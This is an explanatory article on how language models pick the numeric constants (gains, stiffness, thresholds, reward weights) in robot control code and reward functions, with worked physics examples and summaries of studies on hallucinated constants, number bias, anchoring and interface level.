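# How language models choose numbers when they write robot code and reward functions

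## Robot programs, reward functions and the numbers in them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write code as well as prose, and since about 2022 roboticists have used them to write code that makes robots move. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "push the cup 10 cm away from you", and the model replies with a short program that a computer runs to drive a real or simulated robot arm. The program needs numbers for positions, speeds and forces, but the instruction contains only one number, the distance. The model has to choose the rest, including how fast the arm moves, how hard it may press and how close to the goal is close enough.

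### Two routes from an instruction to a motion

The more direct route is policy code, a program that controls the robot when it runs. Policy code calls control primitives, which are functions that engineers have already written for that robot, such as "move the gripper to this position" (the gripper is the robot's hand). The primitive does the difficult work of turning a position into motor commands. The model chooses which primitives to call, in what order, and with what numbers. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) helped to establish this approach.

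The model can instead write a reward function, which contains no movements. It takes a description of the situation (where the cup and the hand are, and how fast the hand is moving) and returns a score. Separate software called an optimiser then looks for movements that score well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls robot programs "action programs" and reward functions "objective programs". It places objective programs further from the motors because a controller or a learned policy stands in between. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), another survey, also treats the two as separate families.

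Optimisers use a reward function in two main ways. Model predictive control plans while the robot is moving. It needs a model of the physics, which the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) writes as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$: from the present state $x_k$ and a command $u_k$, the function $f$ predicts the state one instant later. With that model the controller searches for the sequence of commands that should collect the most reward over a short stretch of future, the horizon. It adds up the score at every step,

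$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $s_t$ the state, $a_t$ the action and $H$ the number of steps in the horizon. Then it sends only the first command, measures where the arm and the cup really are, and plans afresh. Another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), gives the pace on today's hardware as tens or hundreds of such cycles a second. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, paired a language model with a controller of this type.

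Reinforcement learning does its searching in advance, during training. A learning algorithm has a policy, usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to commands, attempt the task many times, mostly in simulation. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to more accumulated reward become more likely. Once training ends, the robot runs the network without the reward function. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and rewrites reward code, uses reinforcement learning. This affects how quickly someone can find a bad constant, because a changed number alters the motion within the same attempt under model predictive control, but only after another training run under reinforcement learning.

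### One task, written both ways

The two pieces of code below are illustrations for the cup instruction. Distances are in metres, x points away from the robot, and z is the height above the table. The cup has a radius of 4 cm. A comment marks every constant, meaning every number written explicitly in the code.

```python
# Policy code: push the cup 10 cm away from the robot
cup = get_position("cup")
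goal_x = cup.x + 0.10                 # POSITION: how far to push (m)
close_gripper()
set_stiffness(300)                    # STIFFNESS (N/m)
move_gripper_to(x = cup.x - 0.08,     # OFFSET: start behind the cup (m)
                y = cup.y,
                z = 0.03,             # POSITION: height over the table (m)
                speed = 0.20)         # SPEED of the approach (m/s)
start_timer()
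while timer() < 10:                   # DURATION: give up after this (s)
    error = goal_x - get_position("cup").x
    if error < 0.005:                 # THRESHOLD: close enough (m)
        break
    if contact_force() > 15:          # THRESHOLD: pressing too hard (N)
        break
    move_gripper(x_speed = 1.0 * error)   # GAIN (m/s per m of error)
stop()
```

```python
# Reward function: the same task, as a score
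def reward(state):
    target_x = state.cup_start_x + 0.10       # TARGET VALUE (m)
    cup_error = abs(state.cup_x - target_x)
    hand_gap = distance(state.hand, state.cup)
    goal  = exp(-20 * cup_error)              # TEMPERATURE (per m)
    reach = exp(-5 * hand_gap)                # TEMPERATURE (per m)
    return (2.0 * goal                        # WEIGHT: cup at its goal
          + 0.5 * reach                       # WEIGHT: hand near the cup
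          - 1.0 * square(state.hand_speed))   # WEIGHT: penalty on speed
```

The program holds nine constants and the reward function six. In each, only the 0.10 comes from the instruction.

### What the constants in the program do

The figures from here on assume a 300 g cup, a friction coefficient of 0.3 between cup and table, and an arm that reaches any commanded speed instantly. A real arm would give somewhat different figures. With the current constants, the gripper covers the 4 cm gap to the cup's side in 0.4 seconds, then pushes more and more slowly as the error shrinks. The loop ends after about 3.4 seconds with the cup half a centimetre short of its goal.

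A tenfold error in a position or offset usually moves the action to the wrong place. A push distance of 1.0 m takes the cup off most tables, and 0.01 m barely moves it. If the cup stands half a metre in front of the robot's base, an offset of 0.8 m puts the starting point behind the base. An offset of 0.008 m puts it inside the cup, so a gripper arriving from above lands on the cup. At a height of 0.30 m the gripper passes over the cup, so the error never shrinks and the arm keeps moving until the ten seconds are up or it runs out of reach. At 0.003 m a slight miscalibration is enough to make the gripper scrape the table.

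With speeds and durations, it matters more whether the number is too high or too low. An approach at 0.02 m/s is slow but otherwise mostly harmless. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at 2.0 m/s the arm carries a hundred times the energy it had at 0.20 m/s, and anything in the way absorbs that energy. A time limit of 1 second stops the push when the cup has travelled only about 4.5 cm. A limit of 100 seconds does no harm unless something jams, in which case the robot may keep pushing for a minute and a half.

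A gain is a multiplier that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Here the gain of 1.0 turns 10 cm of remaining distance into a speed of 0.10 m/s. With a gain of 10, the gripper strikes the cup at 1 m/s, and the cup then slides freely for $v^2/(2\mu g)$, or about 17 cm, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. With a gain of 0.1, the gripper moves so slowly that the cup has moved only 4.5 cm when time runs out, the same as under the one-second limit. If the robot can pull as well as push, a high gain can also make the arm overshoot. When a controller corrects a position ten times a second with gain $k$, each correction multiplies the error by $1 - k/10$. For $k = 3$ the factor is 0.7 and the error shrinks toward zero, but for $k = 30$ it is −2, so the arm swings back and forth across the target, twice as far each time.

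Stiffness is how much force the arm applies per unit of displacement from its target pose. If the target lies 1 cm below the table top, the arm presses on the table with 0.3 N at 30 N/m, 3 N at 300 N/m, and 30 N at 3,000 N/m, which is roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag of flour. An arm with too little stiffness lags behind its target. The cup needs 0.9 N to slide, so the arm trails its target by 3 cm at 30 N/m before the cup moves, compared with 3 mm at 300 N/m. *CEER2* (2026), which describes a controller for humanoid robots, sets the upper limit for commanded stiffness at 600 N/m.

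Stiffness also has a partner that the program above never mentions. In the control law that *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) uses, the hand behaves like a mass on a spring with a damper,

$$M\ddot{x} + D\dot{x} + K(x - x_{ref}) = F_{ext},$$

where $M$ is the inertia, $D$ the damping, $K$ the stiffness, $x_{ref}$ the target pose and $F_{ext}$ the outside force. Setting each damping value to $d = 2\sqrt{mk}$, with $m$ and $k$ the matching entries of $M$ and $K$, lets the hand settle as fast as it can without overshooting. For a mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 300 N/m that gives about 49 N·s/m. If a program raises the stiffness tenfold and the controller leaves the damping at 49, the hand overshoots a new target by about a third and rings like a plucked ruler. If the controller recomputes the damping, it does not. A programmer who sees only `set_stiffness` cannot tell which of the two will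 happen.

Thresholds determine when the program switches from one action to another. With a "close enough" distance of 0.05 m, the push ends halfway. At 0.0005 m, the gripper slows to half a millimetre a second near the end, and noise in the cup's measured position largely determines when the loop stops. The right force threshold depends on what the cup contains. At 1.5 N an empty cup still slides, but a cup that weighs 600 g with its tea needs about 1.8 N, so the loop ends before the cup moves. At 150 N the guard is close to useless. If the cup jams against a kettle, an arm with a stiffness of 300 N/m and a target advancing at 0.10 m/s takes five seconds to build up that much force, while the original threshold would have stopped it after half a second.

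### What the constants in the reward function do

A target value is the value that a reward term steers the robot towards, here a cup position 0.10 m further on. Changing it to 0.01 makes the optimiser produce a 1 cm push. Changing it to 1.0 probably produces no push at all with this reward function. The goal term then equals $e^{-20}$ at the start, about two billionths, and is still less than two hundred-millionths after 10 cm of progress, so the optimiser gains almost no reward by touching the cup.

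The reason is the temperature, the constant $T$ in a term of the form $\exp(-Tx)$, which sets how quickly the term changes with the distance $x$. (It is unrelated to the language-model setting of the same name, which governs the randomness of the output.) With $T = 20$, the goal term is worth 0.14 when the cup starts out, 0.37 when it is halfway and 1 when it arrives, a slope that an optimiser can climb. With $T = 200$, the term stays near zero until the last couple of centimetres. With $T = 2$, it is worth 0.82 before the cup moves, and the entire push adds only 0.18. Judging a temperature therefore requires knowing the distances that will go into the term.

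The function multiplies each term by its weight before adding them up, and only the proportions between the weights affect which motion is best. Multiplying all three weights by ten leaves the best motion unchanged, although some learning algorithms are sensitive to the overall size of the reward. Changing one weight alone can make the task harder to learn. With a weight of 0.5 on keeping the hand near the cup, a hand resting against a cup that has not moved receives about 0.68 per step, and with the cup at its goal it receives 2.41, three and a half times as much. With a weight of 5, those figures become 4.36 and 6.09. A perfect optimiser would still push the cup, because doing so still adds 1.73 per step. A learner working from noisy trials has less reason to push, because a clumsy push that knocks the cup out of reach now loses more than 4 per step. With a weight of 0.05, the problem comes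 earlier, because a hand 40 cm away receives almost no signal that the cup is worth approaching.

The penalty on speed has a simpler effect. At a weight of 0.1, moving the hand at 1 m/s subtracts 0.1 per step, which is small compared with the 2.0 available for reaching the goal. At a weight of 10, even 0.5 m/s subtracts 2.5, which is more than the maximum reward for reaching the goal, so the arm moves very slowly or not at all. Designers sometimes want a heavy penalty. *Tune to Learn* (2026) uses a large weight and a penalty on abrupt command changes to get yielding behaviour from an arm whose controller has high gains.

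### A program that runs and a program that is right

If the model wrote `push_object("cup")` and the robot had no such function, Python would stop at that line with an error naming the missing function, and the model or a person could fix it in seconds. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists similar mistakes in robot code, including references to objects that do not exist and an `approach_distance` passed to a picking function that does not accept one. A wrong number raises no such error. If the code has 1.0 instead of 0.10, Python and the primitive both accept it, and the robot moves. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a robot that tries to grasp something beyond its reach without any explicit error appearing. As Li and colleagues put it, parsing and compiling are useful checks, but passing them does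 not establish success at a physical task.

The size of an error is a poor guide to how visible it will be. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a paper on molecular simulation, distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. A temperature of 3,000 K when the user asked for 300 K is a loud error, because the results are obviously unphysical. A time step of 3 femtoseconds instead of 2 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes and the output looks plausible even though the physics is wrong. Robot code has both kinds of error. People notice a cup flying off the table, but a force threshold of 150 N goes unnoticed until the cup jams.

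The program's own test for success may not catch a wrong number either. In the run with the gain of 10, the cup slides 7 cm past its goal, which makes the error negative. The test, which the model also wrote, only checks that the error is less than 0.005, so the loop ends as it would after a perfect push. Reward functions are worse in this respect because the score is computed from the constants that are in doubt. With the target mistakenly set to 0.01, the goal term starts at 0.82 of its maximum and soon reaches it, so the training curve would look excellent while the cup moves 1 cm.

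## Where the model gets a number

A wrong constant raises no error, so when checking a generated program, it helps to ask where each number came from. A number that reaches the robot has one of four origins. The model copied it from the prompt (all the text the model receives, including the instruction and any worked examples), the program computes it from something the robot has measured, the model recalled an established value from its training data, or the model guessed. The short program below, written for the instruction "lift the 300 g cup", contains all four.

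```python
mass  = 0.300                      # COPIED from the instruction (kg)
g     = 9.81                       # RECALLED: gravity (m/s^2)
mu    = 0.3                        # GUESSED: friction between finger and cup
width = get_width("cup")           # MEASURED by the camera (m)
open_gripper(width + 0.02)         # COMPUTED, with a GUESSED margin (m)
close_gripper(mass * g / (2 * mu)) # COMPUTED grip force (N)
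```

A reader can check a copied number against the prompt and a recalled one against a reference book or data sheet. A computed number is only as accurate as the sensor and the formula behind it. A guess has no source to check, so someone has to measure the quantity or try the value. Here the grip force comes to 4.9 N, which holds the cup if the friction coefficient is 0.3. If the cup is wet and the coefficient is 0.15, the fingers need 9.8 N, so the cup slides out at 4.9 N. The comments mark 0.3 as a guess, but without them it would look no different from 9.81.

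A number can be both recalled and guessed. A gain of 1 is a common starting value in control code, so a model that writes it is repeating a convention, but whether 1 suits a particular arm is still a guess. In the cup-pushing program, the eight constants that the instruction did not supply were conventions or guesses.

### The numbers in Code as Policies

Liang and colleagues published their prompts and the programs the model wrote, so a reader can trace many of the numbers to their source. They used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, at a sampling temperature of 0, so it always produced the most probable next token. Their prompts contained a few examples, each an instruction followed by correct code.

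In one prompt, the example command "move the sun colored block toward the left" comes with code that adds −0.3 to the block's horizontal position. Given the new command "while the left most block is the red block, move it toward the right", the model wrote a program that added +0.3, changing the sign to suit the direction but keeping the size. Another program turned "5cm at a time" into 0.05, so the unit is the metre and "toward" became a move of 30 cm. A person chose that distance when writing the example. If the example had used −0.2, the robot would probably have moved the block 20 cm.

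Asked to "move the red block a bit to the right", the model wrote 0.1, although the only distance in the prompt was 0.3. In a different setting, the program for moving a Coke can "a bit to the right" also used 0.1. Two cases are too few to show that the model has a default value for "a bit", but neither number depends on the size of the object or the space around it. Velocities followed a similar pattern. One program moved a robot right at 0.1 until it detected an apple. Asked to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", the model wrote −0.2.

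Liang and colleagues describe this as common sense about behaviour. The examples support that description for the order of the numbers, since "a bit" gives less than the default and "faster" gives more than before. But nothing in the prompts supports choosing a third of the distance rather than half, or twice the speed rather than one and a half times. The paper presents these programs as demonstrations and doesn't test whether the sizes were what a user would want.

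The gains of a cart-pole controller came from neither the instruction nor an example. Cart-pole is a standard simulated exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The model received a function name that mentioned PD control, the names of the four inputs, and a note that 1 means right and 0 means left. PD control computes a command from an error and from the rate at which the error changes, with a gain on each:

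$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the pole from upright. The model set both gains to 1, and the program pushes the cart right unless $u$ is negative. It worked, for a pole that starts near upright.

The program uses only the sign of $u$, so multiplying both gains by 50 would leave every push the same, and only the ratio between them matters. While the controller holds $u$ near zero, the angle obeys $\dot\theta = -(k_p/k_d)\,\theta$. With equal gains, it shrinks to about a third of its value every second, which is a reasonable pace for this pole. By contrast, in an arm that turns $u$ directly into a motor torque, gains 50 times as high would produce 50 times the torque. Liang and colleagues attributed the success of the default gains to the simplicity of the task, and wrote that more complex control may require tuning the gains from execution feedback,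 which their method did not support. A second controller, for a simulated arm, took the gains as inputs, so the model wrote the formula without choosing them.

### Exact arithmetic on uncertain inputs

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model should answer a spatial question by writing code or by stating the answer. They wrote 51 questions about blocks and bowls whose positions the prompt listed. Some asked for an object, such as the block closest to the blue bowl. Others asked for coordinates, such as three points on a line between two bowls, which counted as correct only if every coordinate was within 1 cm of the true one. The model either answered directly, reasoned step by step in prose before answering, or wrote a program that computed the answer.

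| Questions | Direct answer | Step-by-step prose | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an object (28) | 39% | 68% | 96% |
| Choosing positions (23) | 30% | 48% | 100% |
| Overall | 35% | 58% | 98% |

Step-by-step reasoning handled order and direction, but it failed on precise multi-step calculations. A model that answers in prose has to produce the digits of the result itself, while a model that writes code only has to write the right operation, and Python computes the result. Today's models are much better at arithmetic, so the gap is probably narrower than in 2022, but a program still subtracts two numbers more reliably than a language model.

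The prompt supplied every position, so the test measured only calculation. On a real table, some of the inputs are guesses, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of training environments, tells its forecasting agents that "a guess run through a formula is still a guess". For example, the cup program starts the gripper at `cup.x - 0.08`, which clears the cup. With a saucepan of 10 cm radius, the subtraction is just as exact, but the gripper comes down inside the pan.

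Code can make a guess matter less, though. If the program computes `cup.x - get_radius("cup") - 0.04`, the position and radius, which differ from object to object, come from the camera. The model guesses only the 4 cm clearance, which would work for most things on a table. The program then depends on accurate measurements, and Liang and colleagues thought that inaccurate object detection caused many of their real-world failures.

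### Numbers that the prompt already held

A model may also make up a number even when the prompt supplies it. In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2024) asked three models to program a laboratory arm to pick up a 25 mL measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a 500 mL beaker and put the cylinder back. The prompt described the objects, listed the control primitives and included a worked example. ChatGPT (version 3.5), Google's Bard and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 each wrote ten programs, and none of the 30 completed the task.

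Some programs failed immediately because of missing imports or undefined functions, but the most common errors appeared only when the robot moved. One type is what Chen and Huang call a factual error, where the program contains invented figures even though the prompt gave real ones. One of the printed programs defines the 500 mL beaker as 25 cm tall with a radius of 6.5 cm, which would hold 3.3 litres. A real 500 mL beaker is about 12 cm tall, so a robot using the program's height would pour from far too high. The same program makes the 25 mL cylinder 6.5 cm tall with a radius of 1.25 cm. Those dimensions look believable and give a volume of 32 mL.

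Chen and Huang describe the models as "forgetful" because the programs came out as if details in the prompt were missing or optional. Telling the models that all the information was factual and should not be ignored did not help. Results improved when Chen and Huang provided functions that return the exact dimensions, so that the program looks them up, and restated the important constraints next to the request. ChatGPT then completed the task in 60% of trials, Bard in 70% and LLaMA-2 in 40%. Execution errors fell by about 95% for ChatGPT and Bard and by 83% for LLaMA-2.

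These figures come from one task and ten programs per model, and the models are now several generations old. The published results also combine the two remedies, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The argument for the lookup function is stronger, because the model no longer writes the beaker's height itself and so cannot make it up.

Research on code in general calls this failure hallucination. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), an error is an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what the program is grounded in, and a hallucination otherwise. An off-by-one loop is a bug by this test, but the beaker's height is arguably a hallucination, since debugging can't reveal how tall a beaker is. *SOK* (2025), a review of AI-assisted programming, lists incorrect constants as hallucinations, along with needless copying from the prompt.

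*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for hallucination that are relevant to robot code. Fine-tuning on example answers doesn't explicitly show a model what not to write, so it can reinforce errors that appear often in the examples. Models are also more likely to hallucinate with private code they never saw in training, and a laboratory's own robot software is usually private. The form of a program makes a guess more likely too, because a call such as `set_stiffness()` needs a value in the brackets, and some prompts tell the model to use its best guess.

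There is some evidence that the numbers are the weak part of reward functions too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compared model-written reward functions for a racing game and found that changing only the weights could make nearly all of them, including poor ones, correlate almost perfectly with a good one. Retraining with the new weights improved the driving in one case but was not enough in another. The tuning also needed a good reward function as a target, which a designer starting from nothing does not have.

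### Favourite numbers and borrowed ones

No published study appears to have measured how often model-written robot code uses round constants, how often it repeats a constant from a prompt example, or how much a constant changes when someone repeats or rewords the request. Researchers have measured all three in other text, and the results do not always match what the robot examples suggest.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of open-weight models for a random whole number between 1 and some limit, and calculated the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling replies. In all fifteen families that allowed a comparison, instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the probabilities less even. The favourite number differed from model to model. With a limit of 30, one tuned Gemma model put practically all its probability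 on 17, and a small Qwen model put 99% on 15. Tuned models also avoided round numbers. With a limit of 100, they gave multiples of ten almost none of the probability they would get from an even spread, while the untuned versions gave them about 92% of it.

A person asked for a random number avoids 50 because it does not look random, but a person estimating a length says 50 because they don't know the exact value. The second habit may explain why robot code is full of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises linguistic research on how speakers use round numbers to signal that they are not committed to the exact figure. A model trained on people's code has probably absorbed this habit, so a round constant is weak evidence that nobody measured it. This remains an inference until someone tests it on robot code.

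The strength of these preferences matters more here than which numbers the models favour. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) found that one Qwen model gave 17 a 79% share among the numbers from 1 to 30, while a larger model in the same family split almost evenly between 15 and 17. The preceding text could change the result, and altering a single value inside the smaller model was enough to change its answer from 17 to 15. The experiments do not settle where the preference comes from. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato et al., 2026) treats such preferences as a source of error when a model grades a text from 0 to $N$. It measures the model's bias by asking for random numbers, then corrects the scores for it.

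The closest parallel to "a bit" and "faster" comes from office planning. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to set the share of time that staff spend on a task, using "slightly more", "drastically more" and eight other degrees. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 0.50 in all 30 runs. "Moderately" produced less than "slightly", with a median of 0.45, and the two strongest words produced 0.70. The model's values followed the order of the adverbs only roughly. Tabach did not include a request without an adverb, so 0.50 may be the model's answer to any request for more.

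When the prompt also stated the current share, that figure accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the adverb did. With a starting share of 75%, all ten adverbs led to 80%. Answers also tended to be round when the starting figure was round and irregular when it was irregular, though Tabach judged this by eye and calls it preliminary. If robot code follows the same pattern, the new speed will depend more on the speed already in the prompt than on the word "faster".

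Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number the estimator has just seen. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) adapts the standard test for language models. The model first says whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six small models, though the size of the effect varied widely and its direction occasionally reversed. According to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a model with low confidence in its answer is susceptible to anchoring even when the answer is accurate. A model should have little confidence in a constant it has guessed, so a 0.3 in an example probably has the most influence on constants that nothing else determines.

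### Asking for the same program twice

A model can give different numbers for the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of 0. In Tabach's experiment, four of the ten words produced more than one value over 30 identical requests. Among the prompts that stated a current share, 24% gave more than one value at temperature 0 and 69% did at 0.7. The differences were mostly small, with an average interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the answers) of 0.004 at temperature 0 and 0.015 at 0.7.

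Rewording a request may change a model's number more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot's attempt and score its progress. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over ten repeats of the same request and 0.52 across paraphrases of the same instruction. These models output a score directly, so the result may not carry over to constants inside a written reward function.

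The nearest test of repeatability in robot engineering concerns hardware. *Lang2Morph* (2025) uses a language model to choose the dimensions of a robot hand, and it produced designs for ten tasks in each of three runs. The paper reports a mean distance of 0.0517 between matching designs, which it describes as relatively small. The grasp categories were identical in all three runs. The model chose these dimensions for a physical purpose, but they are not speeds or forces.

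Tests of generated programs have mostly recorded whether the programs succeed. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) had models write planning programs in five independent runs and found standard deviations in success rate of up to 0.55. That is the largest value five success rates can produce, so on the tasks with that deviation, two or three of the programs must have worked almost every time and the rest almost never. We can't tell from these figures whether the failed programs differed from the successful ones in their constants or their structure.

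In reinforcement learning, chance in training adds a further source of variation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) splits the variance of the final performance $J$ into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}[J] = \mathrm{Var}_f\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid f]\big] + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}[R \mid f]\big],$$

where $f$ is the reward function that the model happened to write and $R$ the return that a policy trained on it collects. The first part comes from the model writing different reward functions, and the second from training runs that turn out differently with the same one. The first seemed to dominate in small grid puzzles and the second in simulated continuous movement, which is closer to robotics. A single poor training run is therefore weak evidence against a weight.

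People who use these systems report that results vary. Six participants in the study of *SHRIMP* (2026), a tool for planning robot tasks in ordinary language, said that similar prompts gave different plans. *Agentic RSR* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra behaved differently between runs on the same device, but does not measure this under controlled conditions.

The amount of detail in the request also affects the outcome. *Auto-HSI* (2026) had two DeepSeek V4 models and Gemma 4 write programs for groups of robots, and 91.4% of 270 trials produced the intended behaviour. When the robots had to form a shape, prompts with medium or low detail succeeded in only 68.75% of trials. A less detailed prompt leaves the model more to fill in, which for a formation could include spacings and radii. However, the trials compared the resulting shapes and movements and did not trace the failures to particular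 constants.

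## Positions, speeds, forces and stiffness in policy code

The model has more to fill in when the prompt is vague or the control primitives are basic. If an engineer has already written a function that opens drawers, the model only has to name the drawer. If the functions only move the gripper and close its fingers, the model also has to choose where to hold the handle, how far to pull and perhaps how hard.

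### One task through three interfaces

Suppose a robot has to pick up a peg 5 cm long and push it 2 cm into a hole in a plate. If its interface has a named skill for this, the policy code is one line with no numbers.

```python
insert_peg("peg", "hole")
```

An engineer chose the numbers inside `insert_peg` and probably tested them on a real robot. The skill handles the pegs the engineer had in mind, but if a new peg is twice as long, the model has no argument to change.

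A pose interface takes positions and usually orientations, although the gripper in this example always points straight down. Here `get_position` returns the centre of the peg's top and the centre of the hole's rim, in metres.

```python
peg, hole = get_position("peg"), get_position("hole")
open_gripper()
move_to(peg.x, peg.y, peg.z + 0.10)      # wait above the peg
move_to(peg.x, peg.y, peg.z - 0.01)      # lower the fingers around its top
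close_gripper()
move_to(peg.x, peg.y, peg.z + 0.10)      # lift it
move_to(hole.x, hole.y, hole.z + 0.10)   # carry it over the hole
move_to(hole.x, hole.y, hole.z + 0.02)   # push it 2 cm into the hole
open_gripper()
```

This program needs five constants, and the 0.02 in the final move is easy to get wrong. The fingers hold the peg 1 cm below its top, so its tip is 4 cm below the fingers. When the fingers stop 2 cm above the rim, the tip is 2 cm inside the hole. A model that doesn't account for the peg's length might write `hole.z - 0.02`, which would drive the fingers into the plate.

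With a compliant interface, each move also takes a stiffness and a force limit. The loop below would replace the final `move_to`.

```python
step = 0.003                              # size of the search steps (m)
for dx, dy in [(0, 0), (step, 0), (-step, 0), (0, step), (0, -step)]:
    move_compliant(hole.x + dx, hole.y + dy, hole.z + 0.02,
                   stiffness_xy = 600,    # sideways (N/m)
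                   stiffness_z = 100,     # up and down (N/m)
                   max_force = 10)        # stop above this (N)
```

The arm presses the peg down where the camera saw the hole, then shifts the target 3 mm in four directions, dragging the tip across the plate until it drops in. This adds four constants, for a total of nine, and the new ones depend on each other. While the tip rests on the plate, the target is 2 cm below it, so a stiffness of 100 N/m presses with 2 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tip needs 0.6 N to slide. Shifting the target 3 mm sideways at 600 N/m pulls with 1.8 N at first, so the peg slides about 2 mm before the pull drops to 0.6 N. If the model had written 300 N/m for every direction, the arm would press with 6 N, friction would resist with up to 1.8 N, and the sideways pull would be only 0.9 N. The peg would not move, although 300 N/m is a reasonable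 stiffness for many other jobs.

Exposing more numbers therefore allows more behaviour and more ways to be wrong. The compliant interface can find a hole that the camera misplaced by a couple of millimetres, and the same function could wipe a table or follow the edge of a box. It can also fail through combinations of values that each look sensible. (Writing a reward function instead lets an optimiser find the motion, but the model then has to choose target values.)

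### How success falls as the primitives get simpler

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the interface affected 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing over an object with two arms. Each task had 100 trials at each of four levels, and the model wrote one program per trial.

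| Level | Control primitives | Source of object positions | Usage examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | The simulator's exact values | No |
| S2 | High-level | Cameras | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Cameras | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Cameras | No |

The high-level primitives include `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`, which returns a gripper pose for grasping the cube, and `goto_pose`, which moves the gripper there. At the low level, the model has to find the object in the image, turn its pixels into positions, choose among candidate grasps, convert the chosen pose into joint angles and move the joints.

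Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. At S4, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by seven of the researchers, who each had at least two years' experience of programming robots. The researchers used the same primitives as the models, but they could run a program, read the results and fix it, while the models were judged on their first attempt. The researchers needed less than a day to write a working program for lifting or stacking cubes, and two to three weeks each for peg insertion and the handover.

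Neither level lets the model set a speed, a force or a stiffness in these simulated tasks. `move_to_joints` takes only joint angles, and `close_gripper` takes no argument. The numbers the low level adds are mostly distances and thresholds. One program for lifting a cube waits 10 cm above it, lifts it 25 cm, and treats it as lifted if its average height is over 15 cm. According to a comment in the code, the 15 cm threshold is based on the assumption that the table is at a height of about zero and the cube is about 5 cm tall.

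Even low-level primitives contain numbers that their writers chose. The function that computes joint angles shifts every target by 10.7 cm to allow for the length of the hand, and the grasp planner moves its candidates by 12 cm. If the model had to choose these shifts, every program would contain two more numbers that could make the robot miss the object by the length of a finger.

The models' comments on their own numbers are sometimes wrong. To select a grasp from above, one program accepted any approach direction whose vertical component was below −0.5, with the comment "At least 60 degrees downward tilt". That threshold allows directions up to 60 degrees from straight down, which can be only 30 degrees below the horizontal. Another program left a gap of 0.015 m when placing one object on another, but its comment gave the padding as 1 cm. Fu and colleagues present both programs as examples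 of good reasoning, and the mistakes seem to have done no harm. But a reviewer who relied on the comments would have approved values that differ from those in the code.

### Numbers, logic or perception

Fu and colleagues do not classify failures as numeric, logical or perceptual, but comparing the levels separates some of these causes. S1 and S2 have the same primitives and differ only in where the positions come from, so the drop between them comes from perception. Below S2, part of the drop came from programs crashing more often. The rest came from programs that ran but failed, and for these it is hard to tell whether a bad number or a bad plan was the cause.

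The printed examples contain all three kinds of failure. In a restacking trial, the grasp function returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. That number came from a primitive, not from the model. On a real robot, the gripper was too high when it tried to grasp an apple, which is a wrong position or offset. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote a program for stacking a red cube on a green one that moved to 5 cm above the green cube and opened the gripper without ever picking up the red cube. Because of this logic error, the program would have failed with any height in place of 5 cm.

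In a harder set of 30 tasks, with objects moved or instructions changed, an agent that Fu and colleagues built from these models averaged between 12% and 26% success. They attribute its failures to perception, grasp generation and the control functions. For example, the vision model often marked a can of tomato sauce when the program requested alphabet soup. The planner also ignored obstacles, so an arm that approached at an angle knocked over other objects. Better constants would not have fixed the vision errors, though a higher approach might have avoided some of the collisions.

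### What feedback during the task recovers

In four further settings, the model could write another program after seeing the result of the previous one. The scene did not reset between programs, so the model was recovering during the task rather than rehearsing in simulation beforehand. Returning only the program's printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone. Results were best when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed since the last program.

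With this description, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level primitives than it had using high-level primitives and a single program. It did about as well as it had using high-level primitives and the same description. Feedback can therefore make up for a simpler interface, but it takes time. When Gemini 3 Pro used high-level primitives, a cube-stacking trial took 20 seconds with one program and 114 seconds with several programs and the descriptions.

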